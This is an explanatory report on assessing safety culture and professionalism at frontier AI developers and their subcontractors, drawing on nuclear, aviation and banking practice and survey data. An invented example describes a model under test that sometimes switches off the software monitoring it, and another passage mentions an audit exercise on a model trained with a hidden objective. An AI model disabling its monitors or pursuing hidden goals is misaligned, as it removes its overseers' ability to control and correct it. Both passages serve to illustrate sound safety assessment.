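# Measuring safety culture and professionalism in AI developers and their subcontractors

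## What are safety culture and professionalism?

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions, values and habits that determines how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it competes with speed, cost or output. The idea began in nuclear power and spread to aviation, railways, oil and gas, chemicals and hospitals, where regulators and psychologists have spent decades trying to measure it. Professionalism is a related quality of individuals, who show it by being competent at their work and following ethical and technical standards even when their employer would prefer otherwise. Both qualities matter in the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and in their subcontractors. Experts still disagree about what safety culture is, and assessors look for different things depending on which definition they choose.

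### Origins and definitions

The term "safety culture" comes from the inquiry into the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986. The psychologist James Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, attributed much of the disaster to attitudes. The staff were testing whether a turbine still spinning after a power cut could run the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. Other power stations had refused to run the test because it meant bypassing the reactor's safety systems. Chernobyl's managers agreed to it, and in the last half hour the operators disabled one safety system after another to try to finish it. They had recently won an award for delivering the most electricity to the grid. They also knew little about earlier accidents, because the Soviet authorities released nothing about them, even within the industry.

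After the Chernobyl accident, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) held a review meeting, and its advisory group of safety experts introduced the phrase "safety culture" in the summary report. The phrase came into wide use before anyone had defined it. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) then defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that makes safety an overriding priority, so that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

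The advisory group made two further points alongside the definition. First, attitudes are intangible but leave tangible signs, which an assessor can use to test them. Second, good procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically, because the work also needs alertness, judgement and a sense of accountability. The group expected every organisation to reply that it already worked this way, so it added an appendix of questions for self-examination. The IAEA's 2016 wording, reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), is no longer restricted to nuclear plants and covers "protection and safety" in general.

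Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), considers the IAEA definition incomplete. ONR's *Safety culture assessment and improvement* (2025), a guide for its inspectors, builds a definition from four elements that act on one another:

- Underlying assumptions, which people hold without noticing and find hard to put into words. They often grow out of ways of working that succeeded in the past.
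- The value that every individual and group places on safety. Workers take their cue from managers here, and if they think managers put production first, they follow safety rules less.
- Structures and management systems. These include the informal hierarchy as well as the official one, and the arrangements for rewards, discipline and decisions.
- Behavioural norms, the social rules that colleagues enforce on one another, such as acting on a warning sign or challenging unsafe behaviour.

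ONR says an organisation has a safety culture when these elements produce behaviour that consistently puts safety above competing goals. On a strict reading, a safety culture therefore cannot be bad. Reason and many others do describe some safety cultures as poor, and this looser usage suits measurement better because a scale must cover poor safety cultures as well as good ones.

ONR's scheme resembles an earlier definition, published by Uttal in 1983 and quoted by Reason, in which shared values and beliefs interact with an organisation's structures and control systems to produce behavioural norms. ONR adds unspoken assumptions beneath the values and beliefs, and a test of competing goals at the end. The test is the more useful addition for an assessor, who learns most about a company from decisions in which it had to give something up for safety.

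### Schein's three levels

The emphasis on assumptions goes back to Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who divided culture into three levels. The IAEA's *Safety culture in nuclear installations* (2002) applied his model to safety and is the source of the examples in this table.

| Level | What it consists of | Examples in safety |
|---|---|---|
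| Artefacts | What a visitor can see and hear | A safety policy statement, award ceremonies, the use of safety equipment |
| Espoused values | What people say they support | "Safety is the top priority"; errors are chances to learn |
| Basic assumptions | Beliefs so familiar that people rarely discuss them | Carelessness causes accidents; meeting targets means taking risks; accidents are avoidable |

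Artefacts are easy to collect but hard to interpret. A safety award may reflect pride in careful work, or it may reward a team for keeping its injuries out of the records. Asking people about what they do brings out the espoused values, and often shows that behaviour doesn't match them. For example, a company may call safety a priority while its employees take risks to meet production targets. The assessor can infer from such a mismatch that some deeper assumption is driving the behaviour, but can't yet tell which one.

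Basic assumptions are the hardest level to measure because the people who hold them cannot readily report them. The IAEA guide adds that re-examining a basic assumption provokes anxiety, and people tend to reinterpret events to fit the assumption instead. An IAEA leaflet gives an example from Japan, where there was a widespread assumption before the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi accident that the country's nuclear plants were so safe that an accident on that scale was unthinkable. Staff who shared that belief would have had no reason to mention it in a survey.

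Schein (2014), in *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture*, had little faith in questionnaires. He wrote that most of them deal with how employees feel about their organisation. He preferred group interviews and described a colleague's method for running them. The interviewer asks a group of workers which rules matter in their job, then whether it is ever acceptable to break one, and then why it is acceptable in that situation. The answers to the last question reveal the workers' underlying assumptions. For instance, electrical workers in New York took off their safety glasses in manholes on hot days because the lenses fogged up and they could not see.

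He also doubted that a whole organisation has one set of assumptions about safety. Executives, engineers and front-line operators each form a subculture with its own assumptions. Executives watch the finances and the injury statistics, engineers want more layers of protection than the budget allows, and operators want enough people to do the job. A single score for a company averages over these differences and may describe none of the groups. *A framework for the organizational assumptions underlying safety culture* (Packer, 2002) found that the nuclear industry's literature contained plenty on artefacts and espoused values, but that assumptions, the deepest level, were the least studied and generally poorly understood.

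Enacted values are the priorities that an organisation's decisions reveal, and they lie between its stated values and its hidden assumptions. Siegl, Clarke and colleagues based their model in *Development of a Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI)* on enacted values because these drive behaviour and best predict safety performance. Reason describes how far enacted values drifted in the Victorian Royal Navy. With no major war to fight, captains won promotion by keeping their ships shiny. Crews could see from these promotions that appearance came before staying afloat, even though no admiral had said so, and they took watertight doors off their hinges and polished them until they no longer kept out water.

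### Culture and climate

Safety climate is staff's reported perception of how much priority safety gets at a given moment, usually measured by survey. The concept is older than safety culture. Li, Goerlandt and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptualizing the Contextual Dynamics of Safety Climate and Safety Culture Research*, trace it to a 1980 paper by Zohar, six years before Chernobyl. The IAEA's 2002 guide describes climate as more conscious and short-lived, and culture as more permanent and deeply ingrained. Campbell points out that a snapshot of an organisation might look different depending on whether its operations were on time or behind schedule.

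Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2018) report that organisational scholars recommend observation and interviews for studying culture, and questionnaires for studying climate. However, Campbell found that most studies of how to assess or promote safety culture had dealt with climate, and even the questionnaire that ONR commissioned has "safety culture" in its name. Scholars also disagree about how the two relate. Li and colleagues describe one camp that treats climate as a component of culture, and another that treats culture as the conditions, set by senior management, in which a climate appears.

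The National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024), a chapter in an American report on aviation hazards, concludes that surveys can represent culture only at a surface level and at a specific moment. A survey score is therefore evidence about culture, but it is sometimes misleading. For example, workers who believe a severe accident is impossible could sincerely report an excellent safety climate.

### Informed culture

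In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, Reason (1997) asked how an organisation could deliberately engineer a safety culture. In industries with elaborate safeguards, accidents are too rare to guide managers. When he wrote, the fatal accident rate in commercial aviation had stayed at around one per million departures for 25 years, so managers could learn almost nothing from a good or bad year. He observed that people in such industries easily forget to be afraid. His answer was an informed culture, in which the people who run a system know at any given time what its safety depends on. An informed culture has four elements.

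A reporting culture is one in which people report errors and near misses, including their own. Reason listed what persuades them to report: confidentiality, a report collector with no power to punish, quick and useful feedback, and a form that is easy to fill in. Trust matters more than any of these, and it depends on a just culture, in which everyone knows which behaviour is acceptable and which is not. Reason rejected the popular idea of a "no blame" culture. Workers usually know which colleagues are reckless, and they lose respect for managers who tolerate them.

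He illustrated the line with three aircraft technicians who each miss a crack in a fuselage at night. The first follows the airline's policy and uses a work stand and bright lights. The second walks underneath with a flashlight to save himself the trouble. The third also uses a flashlight from the ground, but only because the stand is broken, no strong lights are available, the shift is short-staffed and the aircraft is about to leave. The outcome is the same each time, but only the second technician deserves blame, because he broke the rules to save effort. The third broke them too, but the airline is responsible for the broken stand.

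The remaining elements concern how an organisation uses the information. A flexible culture adapts its approach to safety, for example by changing a procedure that causes errors. A learning culture is willing and able to reform in response to what people report. Reason thought that even an excellent organisation would have undiscovered weaknesses, and that the crucial difference between organisations was what they did about the weaknesses they knew of.

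Schein and Reason thus lead an assessor to different evidence. The National Academies describe Reason's view as resting more on what an organisation has and does than on what it is. Reason argued that managers can change practices more easily than beliefs, and that people who act differently may come to think differently. His approach also helps with measurement, because an outsider can check whether a reporting channel exists and how long managers take to act on a report. Checking only that the channel exists is not enough, since a company can have one that nobody trusts.

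### Professionalism

Professionalism consists of competence and adherence to standards that do not come from the employer. Safety regulators address competence quite directly. ONR's licence conditions, for example, allow only "suitably qualified and experienced persons" to perform duties that may affect safety on a nuclear site. The standards from outside the employer come from occupations. Schein noted that engineers and doctors belong to occupational groups whose assumptions are shared across companies and even countries. A professional under pressure from a manager can appeal to those shared standards.

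An engineer can be fully professional while her company's safety culture is poor. In an invented case, a well-trained engineer at an AI company tests a new model before release. She runs the tests properly and finds that the model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. She writes up the result, explains it to her manager and refuses to approve the release. The manager thanks her, files the report, finds a colleague who will approve, and releases the model on the planned date. An assessor who judged the company by the qualifications and integrity of its staff would rate it highly and miss the evidence of a poor safety culture, which is how the manager handled her warning.

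Real firms have behaved similarly. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed in 1995, its London managers noticed that they could not account for tens of millions of pounds in their Singapore office's dealings. The Group Treasurer later conceded that there was no excuse for not balancing the books first but said, in a remark Reason quotes, that "there was always something else more pressing".

Some definitions of safety culture overlap with professionalism. *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Performance in Intensive Care Units* quotes a common one that includes competencies, and the IAEA's 1991 report lists knowledge and competence among the elements of attention to safety. The two qualities also affect each other. Reason's technician with the broken stand was conscientious, but his employer's neglect led him to do a poor inspection. However, a company can hire excellent people and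 ignore them, and an assessment that merges the two qualities will miss this case, which matters most. An employee who resigns in protest, as some AI company staff did in 2026, shows something about her own standards, but her account of the company still needs checking.

### AI developers, subcontractors and written rules

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Which companies qualify changes as the technology advances. A company that only builds products on another company's model is not a frontier AI developer.

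A subcontractor is an outside firm or worker that does part of a developer's work. The term covers people who label training data, specialists the developer hires to test its models, security firms and data centre operators. It does not cover a government body that tests models on its own authority. The rough equivalent in nuclear power is what the IAEA's 1991 report calls supporting organisations, which design, manufacture, build and do research for a plant. They are mainly responsible for the quality of what they deliver, while the operator keeps formal responsibility for the plant's safety. Under the same division, a labelling firm would be responsible for accurate labels and the developer for the model.

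Researchers have already extended the concept from industrial plants to laboratories. *"Business as usual"?*, a study of biotechnology, uses "safety culture" to mean the safety-related beliefs and practices of the people who do research and development, including managers. The term should have a similar meaning in an AI company, where the hazard comes largely from what researchers and engineers build.

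Most frontier developers have published a safety framework, a policy on how they will identify and manage severe risks from their models. In Schein's terms, a framework is an artefact that records espoused values. It can still matter a great deal, since Reason and ONR both count policies and controls among the things that shape behaviour. But some rules do not fit the work. Reason cites a survey of human performance problems in nuclear power that traced about 60% of the errors to inadequate or unworkable procedures. Rules also compete with other goals. Reason writes that every company must keep its risks as low as reasonably practicable and still stay in business, and he cites estimated returns in oil exploration that rise with risk, from about 8% at very low risk to 12% at moderate risk and up to 15% at high risk.

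No framework can anticipate every situation, so somebody has to decide, often under a deadline, whether an ambiguous test result counts as a failure. If two developers published identical frameworks, staff at one might delay a launch until they understood the result, while staff at the other might search the text for a reading that allowed the launch.

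## Which attributes can be measured, and how?

Safety culture can't be measured directly, so an assessor would have to split it into attributes, such as leadership or willingness to report, and look for signs of each. The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) describes five ways to do this: document reviews, questionnaires, interviews, observation and focus groups. How well each works depends on the attribute. For example, employees are well placed to say whether their manager listens to them, but not to judge their own competence.

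### The nuclear industry's lists

The nuclear industry has two prominent lists of attributes. INPO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012) comes from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies founded after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. It sorts ten traits into three groups:

- Individual commitment to safety: personal accountability, a questioning attitude and safety communication.
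- Management commitment to safety: leadership accountability, decision-making and a respectful work environment.
- Management systems: continuous learning, problem identification and resolution, an environment for raising concerns, and work processes.

The IAEA's *A Harmonized Safety Culture Model* (2020), a working document rather than an official publication, drops the groups but keeps the ten traits under nearly the same names. The traits match closely because in 2011 and 2012 the IAEA, INPO, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and other regulators agreed to align several sets of guidance. Organisations had struggled to follow them because they meant much the same thing but used different structures.

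INPO divides its traits into 40 attributes, and the IAEA divides its traits into 43. Five of the IAEA's attributes have no separate entry in INPO's list: transparency towards regulators and the public, engaging employees, coping when no procedure applies, keeping facilities in good order, and developing leaders. Otherwise the lists differ mainly in how they group attributes. For instance, INPO puts "procedure adherence" under work processes, while the IAEA puts it under individual responsibility.

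This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because at least three people, from INPO, the NRC and the French utility EDF, worked on both documents. The industry has settled on a useful common vocabulary, but the two documents do not independently confirm the same ten components. ONR also warns its inspectors that surveys built on the IAEA's structure may lack validity, because academic studies found that several attributes do not relate to the trait they are grouped under. The IAEA says the model is not a checklist, and INPO advises leaders to watch trends rather than absolute values.

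Both lists include an attribute that would transfer well to AI, which is that people should establish that an action is safe before they go ahead, rather than going ahead until somebody shows that it is unsafe. An assessor could check the records of a model release to see who had the burden of proof. If the safety team had to demonstrate danger in order to stop the launch, the company put the burden on the wrong side.

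Neither list has a trait for competence or ethics. Competence appears under training and staffing, and honesty under trust and openness. That is reasonable for a nuclear plant, where licensing rules deal with competence separately, but it leaves a gap in an assessment of an AI company. Surveys from banking help to fill that gap. The Financial Services Culture Board (FSCB), originally called the Banking Standards Board, asked staff at British banks and building societies about competence and ethics every year from 2016 to 2022.

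In the table below, the survey statements on competence and ethics come from the FSCB, and the others from the British nuclear inventory by Siegl and colleagues. The signs for AI companies are analogies rather than tested measures.

| Attribute | A statement for staff to agree or disagree with | Evidence from records or observation | What stays hidden | Equivalent sign in an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
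| Leadership | "Senior leaders practice what they preach when it comes to safety" | Budgets, promotions, minutes of decisions | Pressure in private conversations | Launches delayed on safety grounds |
| Communication | "Senior leaders set clear safety standards" | Shift handovers; who received a warning, and when | Information that people never knew they lacked | Time from a raised concern to a reasoned reply |
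| Challenge | "If something seems unsafe, I stop and question why" | Objections in meetings and their effect | Objections nobody voiced | Release decisions that changed after staff objected |
| Reporting | "People who raise safety issues are seen as troublemakers" | Reports, the action taken and the time it took | Events nobody reported or recorded | Share of logged incidents that staff had reported themselves |
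| Accountability | "People at this organisation get away with poor safety behaviour" | Disciplinary cases, compared by rank | Informal favours and quiet departures | What happened to a senior person who skipped a required test |
| Competence | "I am confident in the ability of people in my area to identify risks" | Examinations, simulator tests, samples of work | Gaps in knowledge that the whole field shares | Share of deliberately planted faults that evaluators find |
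| Ethics | "In my organisation I see instances where unethical behaviour is rewarded" | Bonuses, promotions, misconduct files | Compromises that people no longer notice | Later careers of staff who refused to approve a release |

### Leadership and communication

Leaders show a commitment to safety when they use their control over money, promotions and deadlines to support it. Siegl and colleagues ask workers whether leaders talk about safety clearly and often, whether their behaviour matches what they say, and whether they take suggestions seriously and act on them. When testing draft questions, participants repeatedly said that their answer depended on which leaders a question referred to, so the researchers wrote separate questions for senior leaders and line managers.

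On a scale from 1 to 5, British nuclear workers rated their line managers 4.28 for consistency between words and behaviour, but their senior leaders only 3.59. A single question about "management" would have hidden this difference. In an AI company, the same question could combine ratings of a team leader who protects time for testing with ratings of a chief executive who announces the launch date before testing has begun.

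The gap doesn't prove that the senior leaders behaved worse, because workers see their line manager every day and may judge senior leaders largely on hearsay. Senior leaders also leave more records than anyone else. ONR suggests that assessors read the business strategy, committee minutes, the reward policy and performance appraisal forms, which show whether managers have any safety objectives. An assessor can also sit in on a board meeting, although directors may behave better than usual when observed.

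Delayed launches are a good sign of leadership in an AI company because a delay costs money. But a company could relabel an ordinary engineering delay as a safety delay, and a company that plans well may seldom need one. The assessor should therefore ask for the dated test result, the decision that followed and the name of the person who made it, both for delayed launches and for launches that went ahead despite a concern. She would learn more from the records of ten launches that went ahead on schedule after ambiguous test results than from one delay that the company announced to the press.

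Communication is good when safety information reaches the people who need it. Both nuclear lists treat the flow of information up the hierarchy as no less important than the flow down. Surveys can show whether staff think their managers communicate well, and one statement in the inventory is about whether the line manager "has difficult conversations to uphold safety standards". But a survey can't reveal information that never arrived, because the people who missed it don't know they missed it. An assessor can look for such gaps by picking one worrying test result, listing everyone who needed to know about it, and asking each of them when they heard and what they were told.

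The time from a raised concern to a reply is easy to calculate if a company logs both. A company can easily game this measure with automatic acknowledgements, so the assessor should count only replies that give a decision and the reasons for it, which both nuclear lists expect leaders to explain. Averages can also mislead. If a company answers 95 minor concerns within a day and leaves five serious ones for 100 days, its average reply time is about six days. The assessor should look at the slowest replies and at how serious those concerns were.

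### Challenge, reporting and accountability

Challenge is the willingness to question a procedure, an assumption or a senior colleague. In the British nuclear survey, it had the highest score of the six dimensions (4.40 out of 5), and accountability had the lowest (3.44). Siegl and colleagues take the challenge score as a sign of the industry's strength. I think the wording of the questions may explain part of the gap between the two scores.

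Its sample statements on challenge are mostly about the respondent's own conduct, such as "I challenge procedures if they do not seem safe", while those on accountability are about other people. Most people judge themselves generously. The FSCB tried to guard against this bias after its first survey by replacing a statement about the respondent's own ability to identify risks with one about people in their area.

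Watching a meeting gives better evidence of whether people challenge decisions. The assessor can note whether junior staff speak, whether the chair invites objections and whether an objection ever changes the decision. A meeting without objections is hard to interpret, because the participants may agree, be afraid to object, or have settled the argument beforehand. Private interviews afterwards can help distinguish these cases. At an AI company, the assessor could also compare the first draft of a release decision with the final version and ask who caused the changes.

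Surveys should measure separately whether employees believe it is safe to report a concern and whether they believe somebody will act on it, because reporting depends on both. British nuclear workers scored 3.81 on feeling safe to report but only 3.44 on confidence that their concerns would lead to action. In the Banking Standards Board's *Annual Review 2018/2019*, 63% of bank employees who had wanted to raise a concern in the past year said they had done so. Of those who spoke up, 40% felt that nobody had listened or taken them seriously, and another 19% were unsure, so only about a quarter of the people with a concern both raised it and felt heard. Advertising a reporting hotline would not by itself help the employees who had already spoken up and felt ignored.

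The number of reports is a poor measure on its own. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked 1,028 financial firms about bullying, discrimination and other misconduct that they had recorded between 2021 and 2023, and found that allegations had increased. The FCA had warned beforehand that a high number could indicate a healthy culture in which people feel able to speak up, and a low number the opposite. Siegl and colleagues looked for safety records to compare nuclear sites, but left them out because they found no common measure and each site's figures depended partly on its own reporting culture.

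An assessor needs to know how many events there were to report. This is easier at AI companies because their computer systems record a great deal automatically. Suppose the logs show that a model gained access to something it should not have 20 times in a year, and staff reported 15 of those cases. The reporting rate is then 75%, and the assessor can ask about the five unreported cases. This method only works for events that the logs capture, so it would miss a researcher who had doubts about a test and kept them to herself.

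Accountability means that people at every rank answer for their conduct and are treated fairly when they do. An assessor can use disciplinary files to compare how a company treated people of different ranks who did similar things. If it dismissed a contractor for skipping a check but promoted a research director who did the same, its policy on fair treatment would be weak evidence of accountability. But comparable cases are rare, and some end in a private settlement. INPO's list offers an easier test, which is whether one identifiable person is accountable for each safety decision. An assessor can pick several past releases and ask for the name of the person who accepted the risk for each.

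Rules from outside a company may strengthen accountability. After the financial crisis, Britain introduced a regime that makes named senior managers in banks answerable to regulators for their areas. In the Banking Standards Board's survey, responses improved most between 2016 and 2018 on the statement that senior leaders take responsibility when things go wrong. The Board linked this to the regulators' focus on leadership, which is plausible, but the survey had no comparison group of banks outside the regime.

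### Competence

Competence is the ability to do a task properly, including recognising when it is beyond one's skills. The FSCB asked bank staff whether they agreed that people in their organisation have the skills and knowledge to do their jobs well, that they themselves are encouraged to keep learning, and that people in their area can identify risks. Colleagues see each other's work, so their opinions are useful. But they can't detect a gap that they all share, so Chernobyl's operators, for example, might well have rated one another highly.

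High-hazard industries test people directly. In the United States, anyone who operates the controls of a commercial nuclear reactor needs a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Candidates must meet medical requirements and pass a written examination and an operating test, which includes work on a simulator. The licence applies to a particular plant and lasts six years, during which the operator must keep training and passing further tests. These tests give an assessor evidence that doesn't depend on colleagues' opinions, and licensing lets the NRC remove operators who fall short. But passing an examination doesn't show how an operator behaves on a night shift when the plant is behind schedule.

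In Britain, Licence Condition 12, the rule about suitably qualified and experienced people, requires a nuclear site's operator to identify the relevant roles, decide what each requires and show that the person in the role meets the requirement. ONR extends the rule to people who assess safety culture, because their findings may change how a site operates.

ONR also objects to the IAEA's requirement that assessors be "recognised experts", because a person may gain recognition through skill at marketing. ONR instead looks for deep knowledge and advanced skills, typically with a qualification in organisational psychology. The same caution applies to AI safety, a young field with many well-known people and few agreed tests of skill.

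AI engineers and evaluators have no equivalent of the reactor operator's licence. Employers rely on degrees, publications, interviews and previous work. Some professional bodies offer certificates, such as the International Association of Privacy Professionals' qualification in AI governance, but passing an exam in law and risk management doesn't show that someone can find a dangerous capability in a new model. That skill is hard to test partly because examiners need to know the right answers. An instructor running a reactor simulator knows which fault she has introduced, but perhaps nobody knows everything a new model can do.

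An examiner can test evaluators by training a model to have a hidden flaw, giving them the model without saying what the flaw is, and recording how many find it. Anthropic ran such an exercise in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective, and three of the four teams discovered it. Regular tests like this would be the closest equivalent to a simulator examination, although evaluators who find planted flaws may still miss those that arise naturally.

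A developer could adopt the British nuclear rule without waiting for a licensing system. It would list the roles that can affect safety, such as running dangerous-capability tests, configuring the isolated environments where models run, and approving releases. For each role, it would record the required skills and keep evidence that the current holder has them. An assessor could then choose ten names, including some contractors, and ask to see the evidence.

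### Ethics and the bank surveys

Ethics is harder to measure than competence, because people who behave badly have a reason to hide it. The FSCB asked employees what they saw around them, since asking whether they were honest themselves would be useless. Its four statements on honesty were that senior leaders mean what they say, unethical behaviour gets rewarded, colleagues act honestly and ethically, and it is difficult to progress "without flexing my ethical standards". The last is particularly good because it concerns a conflict between conscience and career that the respondent may have faced.

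The surveys grew out of the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission recommended a professional body for banking in 2013, and the Banking Standards Board opened in 2015 as a voluntary organisation funded by its members. The Board chose nine characteristics that it expected of any good culture, including honesty, openness and competence, and wrote 36 statements about them. It did not aim to measure or rank culture directly, because it believed that firms with different cultures can serve their customers equally well.

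Staff answered each statement on a five-point scale. The FSCB weighted the answers 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, from least to most favourable, and converted the result to a score out of 100. The score for honesty was the average of the scores for its four statements. This method is simple and makes banks easy to compare, but it can conceal a divided workforce. A bank scores 50 if everyone chooses the middle answer, but also if half the staff strongly agree and half strongly disagree, which is a much more urgent problem.

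The FSCB sensibly ran the survey itself, collected no names, mixed favourable and unfavourable statements, and threw out responses from anyone who strongly agreed or strongly disagreed with all 36. Even so, only 34% to 42% of the staff it approached took part each year. The employees who didn't answer may have been busier, more cynical or more frightened than those who did.

The 2017 survey drew more than 36,000 responses from 25 institutions. According to the summary in Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2018), 27% of respondents would worry about the consequences for themselves if they raised concerns about how their organisation worked, and only 49% said colleagues did not get defensive when challenged. Most scores had improved since 2016, but they barely changed in 2018, when 72,024 people at 26 firms responded, even though the banks were still spending time and money on their cultures.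 Opinions of leaders kept improving, and the Financial Services Culture Board listed leadership among the areas that improved most between 2016 and 2022.

It is less clear whether a bank with better scores treated its customers better. Wainwright, the FSCB's head of data science, called this "a very difficult relationship to robustly demonstrate", because doing so requires many firms, many years and good data on what happened afterwards. There are far fewer frontier AI developers than banks, so the relationship would be even harder to demonstrate for them.

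The public could not use the results to choose a bank either, because the Banking Standards Board gave each firm's report to the firm's directors and did not publish it. Confidentiality probably made banks more willing to join and their staff more willing to be frank, but it also removed most of the outside pressure to improve. The FSCB was still solvent when it closed in 2023, but its directors did not think membership income could sustain it in the medium term. *Understanding Best Practice in Industry Self-Regulation*, an academic study of the FSCB, describes the closure as part of a recurring cycle of financial regulation and deregulation. A similar body for AI developers would need funding that its members could not withdraw when they lost interest.

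### Professional codes

The best-known professional code in computing is the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals. The ACM last revised it in 2018. Under the code, members should avoid harm, thoroughly evaluate the risks of computer systems and report signs of danger, and they may need to blow the whistle if leaders fail to act.

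The ACM can end the membership of someone who breaks its code, but it can't expel anyone from the profession. A British doctor removed from the medical register can no longer lawfully practise, whereas an AI engineer who loses her ACM membership can keep working, and her employer may never have known she was a member. The threat of losing a licence also protects honest professionals, because a doctor can tell her manager that she would be struck off for doing what he asks, while an engineer can only say that it would be wrong.

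Codes of ethics seem to have little effect when people merely read them. In 2018, Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave software engineering students and professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas. Participants told to consider the ACM code made much the same decisions as those who never saw it. A code could still help an employee who has already decided to object and wants something to cite. An assessor should therefore ask when people have invoked the code and what the company did next, and give little credit for a signed copy in a personnel file.

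### Indicators gathered without asking staff

Surveys and interviews require a company's cooperation, and its employees may be afraid to answer candidly. Tom Reader and colleagues at the London School of Economics have studied an alternative that they call unobtrusive indicators of culture. These come from existing material, such as annual reports, executives' public statements and the reviews that employees post online. A researcher chooses an attribute, finds relevant text and converts it into a number, such as the proportion of reviews that complain about managers ignoring bad news. This makes it possible to compare many companies over several years without their permission.

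The method is attractive for studying AI developers, but it has serious weaknesses. People who post reviews are not a random sample of staff, and a company can encourage satisfied employees to post them. Few reviews discuss safety, and a small safety team may produce only a handful. Annual reports and speeches mostly record espoused values. Once a company learns which phrases raise its score, it can use them more often.

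An outside view can also be wrong about an organisation that has nothing to hide. For *An Independent Culture Assessment of the Office for Nuclear Regulation* (ONR), Clarke, Holman and Siegl surveyed 312 staff, held 19 interviews and nine focus groups, read more than 60 documents and observed seven meetings and other interactions. ONR says it values being supportive, fair, accountable and open-minded. Only supportiveness clearly governed behaviour both inside and outside the organisation. The other three values were apparent in ONR's dealings with outsiders but less well established among its own staff.

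Clarke and colleagues also found that reputation was central to ONR's culture, although it was not one of the four stated values. Staff wanted ONR to look effective because it needs credibility to influence nuclear operators, but the same concern could make it averse to risk and closed to challenge. An analysis of published material would probably have missed this. Public evidence is more useful for deciding where to look. For example, if several former employees of an AI company complain online about rushed testing, an assessor who gains access to the company should ask for the test schedules first.

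## How does the nuclear industry measure safety culture?

Nuclear companies usually survey their staff, then use interviews, focus groups, documents and observation to find out why staff answered as they did. British companies increasingly use the Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI), which Siegl and colleagues at the University of Manchester built for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). *Development of a safety culture model and measure* (Shaw, 2023) explains that ONR commissioned it in 2022 because there was little evidence that some existing surveys measured what they claimed to. ONR worries that flawed surveys will lead companies to make poor decisions about safety.

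The NISCI is worth examining closely because its developers published how they tested it. Their work shows that a good questionnaire takes a lot of effort to develop, and that much about it remains unproven even then.

### Writing the questions

Siegl and colleagues read earlier models of safety culture, including Reason's and the IAEA's, and interviewed ten experts. They then drafted a model with six dimensions: leadership, immersion, accountability, challenge, reporting and compliance. Immersion is the extent to which employees feel valued and involved, rather than losing interest when somebody mentions safety.

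The researchers tried to ask people only about things they could observe. The IAEA's model treats decision-making as a separate trait, but a worker can't easily judge how somebody else reached a decision. The NISCI instead has statements about what managers visibly do, such as whether they make changes after hearing feedback on safety.

To write the statements, the team studied older surveys and interviewed 15 people at eight of the 17 companies licensed to run nuclear sites in Britain. Fourteen employees and contractors then tested the draft in think-aloud interviews, describing what came to mind as they filled it in. These interviews led the researchers to write separate statements about senior leaders and line managers, and to replace "front-line workers" with "workers".

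Think-aloud tests can catch faults that statistics would miss. For example, if half the respondents take "leaders" to mean the chief executive and half take it to mean their supervisor, the average will still look normal. After these tests, the survey had 90 statements in 20 sub-dimensions.

### Two surveys and factor analysis

The first survey went to eight licensees and drew 952 responses. Siegl and colleagues analysed them with confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers sort the survey's statements into groups in advance and software calculates how closely the answers fit those groups. For example, people who agree with one of four statements about whether their line manager listens should tend to agree with the other three, because they have the same manager in mind. If the answers to one statement vary with opinions of senior leaders instead, it belongs in a different group.

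The draft matched poorly because too many statements tracked more than one dimension, so the team merged some sub-dimensions and removed 22 statements. The remaining 68 scored 0.94 on the comparative fit index, where 1 is a perfect match and the team considered 0.90 acceptable.

In April 2023, a second survey drew 3,480 responses from 15 dutyholders, the organisations legally responsible for safety at nuclear sites. They ran working reactors, defence sites, waste stores and a plant still under construction. The fit index fell to 0.90, and some other fit measures narrowly missed the team's thresholds. The researchers merged more sub-dimensions and cut eight more statements, which raised the index to 0.92. The final inventory has six dimensions, 15 sub-dimensions and 60 statements.

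The team merged compliance into reporting, which makes the results harder to interpret because a statement about following procedures now counts towards a company's reporting score. The industry averaged 3.80 out of 5 for reporting, but without compliance the figure would be about 3.6. A company whose staff follow rules carefully but have given up raising concerns could therefore get a respectable reporting score.

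The researchers also fitted the final version to the same answers that had prompted the changes, and they don't describe a third survey to confirm it. Even a perfect fit would show only that the statements form coherent groups. Questions about a canteen's food, prices and queues might also form a coherent group without measuring safety.

The dimensions also overlap. In the first survey, the correlations between them ranged from 0.33 to 0.85, so some rise and fall together, and small differences between their scores deserve little weight. Scores for line managers correlated at 0.78 to 0.84 with an existing safety climate questionnaire, which suggests that this part of the NISCI measures much the same thing as an ordinary climate survey. Scores for senior leaders correlated less strongly with the questionnaire, at 0.54 to 0.58, so they probably add more information that it doesn't capture.

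### The industry's scores

The table gives two averages for each sub-dimension. The first, from Siegl and colleagues, weights every respondent equally. The second, from ONR's *A Practical Guide for Enhancing Safety Culture* (2026), weights every organisation equally so that large ones do not dominate. The last column gives ONR's suggested trigger for a closer look, one standard deviation below the average organisation's score. All scores run from 1 to 5.

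| Dimension | Sub-dimension | Average respondent | Average organisation | Investigate at or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior leadership | Communication | 3.80 | 3.99 | 3.74 |
| | Consistency | 3.59 | 3.79 | 3.50 |
| | Openness | 3.91 | 4.09 | 3.88 |
| Line management | Communication | 4.01 | 4.16 | 3.96 |
| | Consistency | 4.28 | 4.42 | 4.26 |
| | Openness | 4.07 | 4.21 | 4.04 |
| Immersion | Feeling valued | 3.54 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
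| | Disengagement (reversed, so high is good) | 4.04 | 4.14 | 3.94 |
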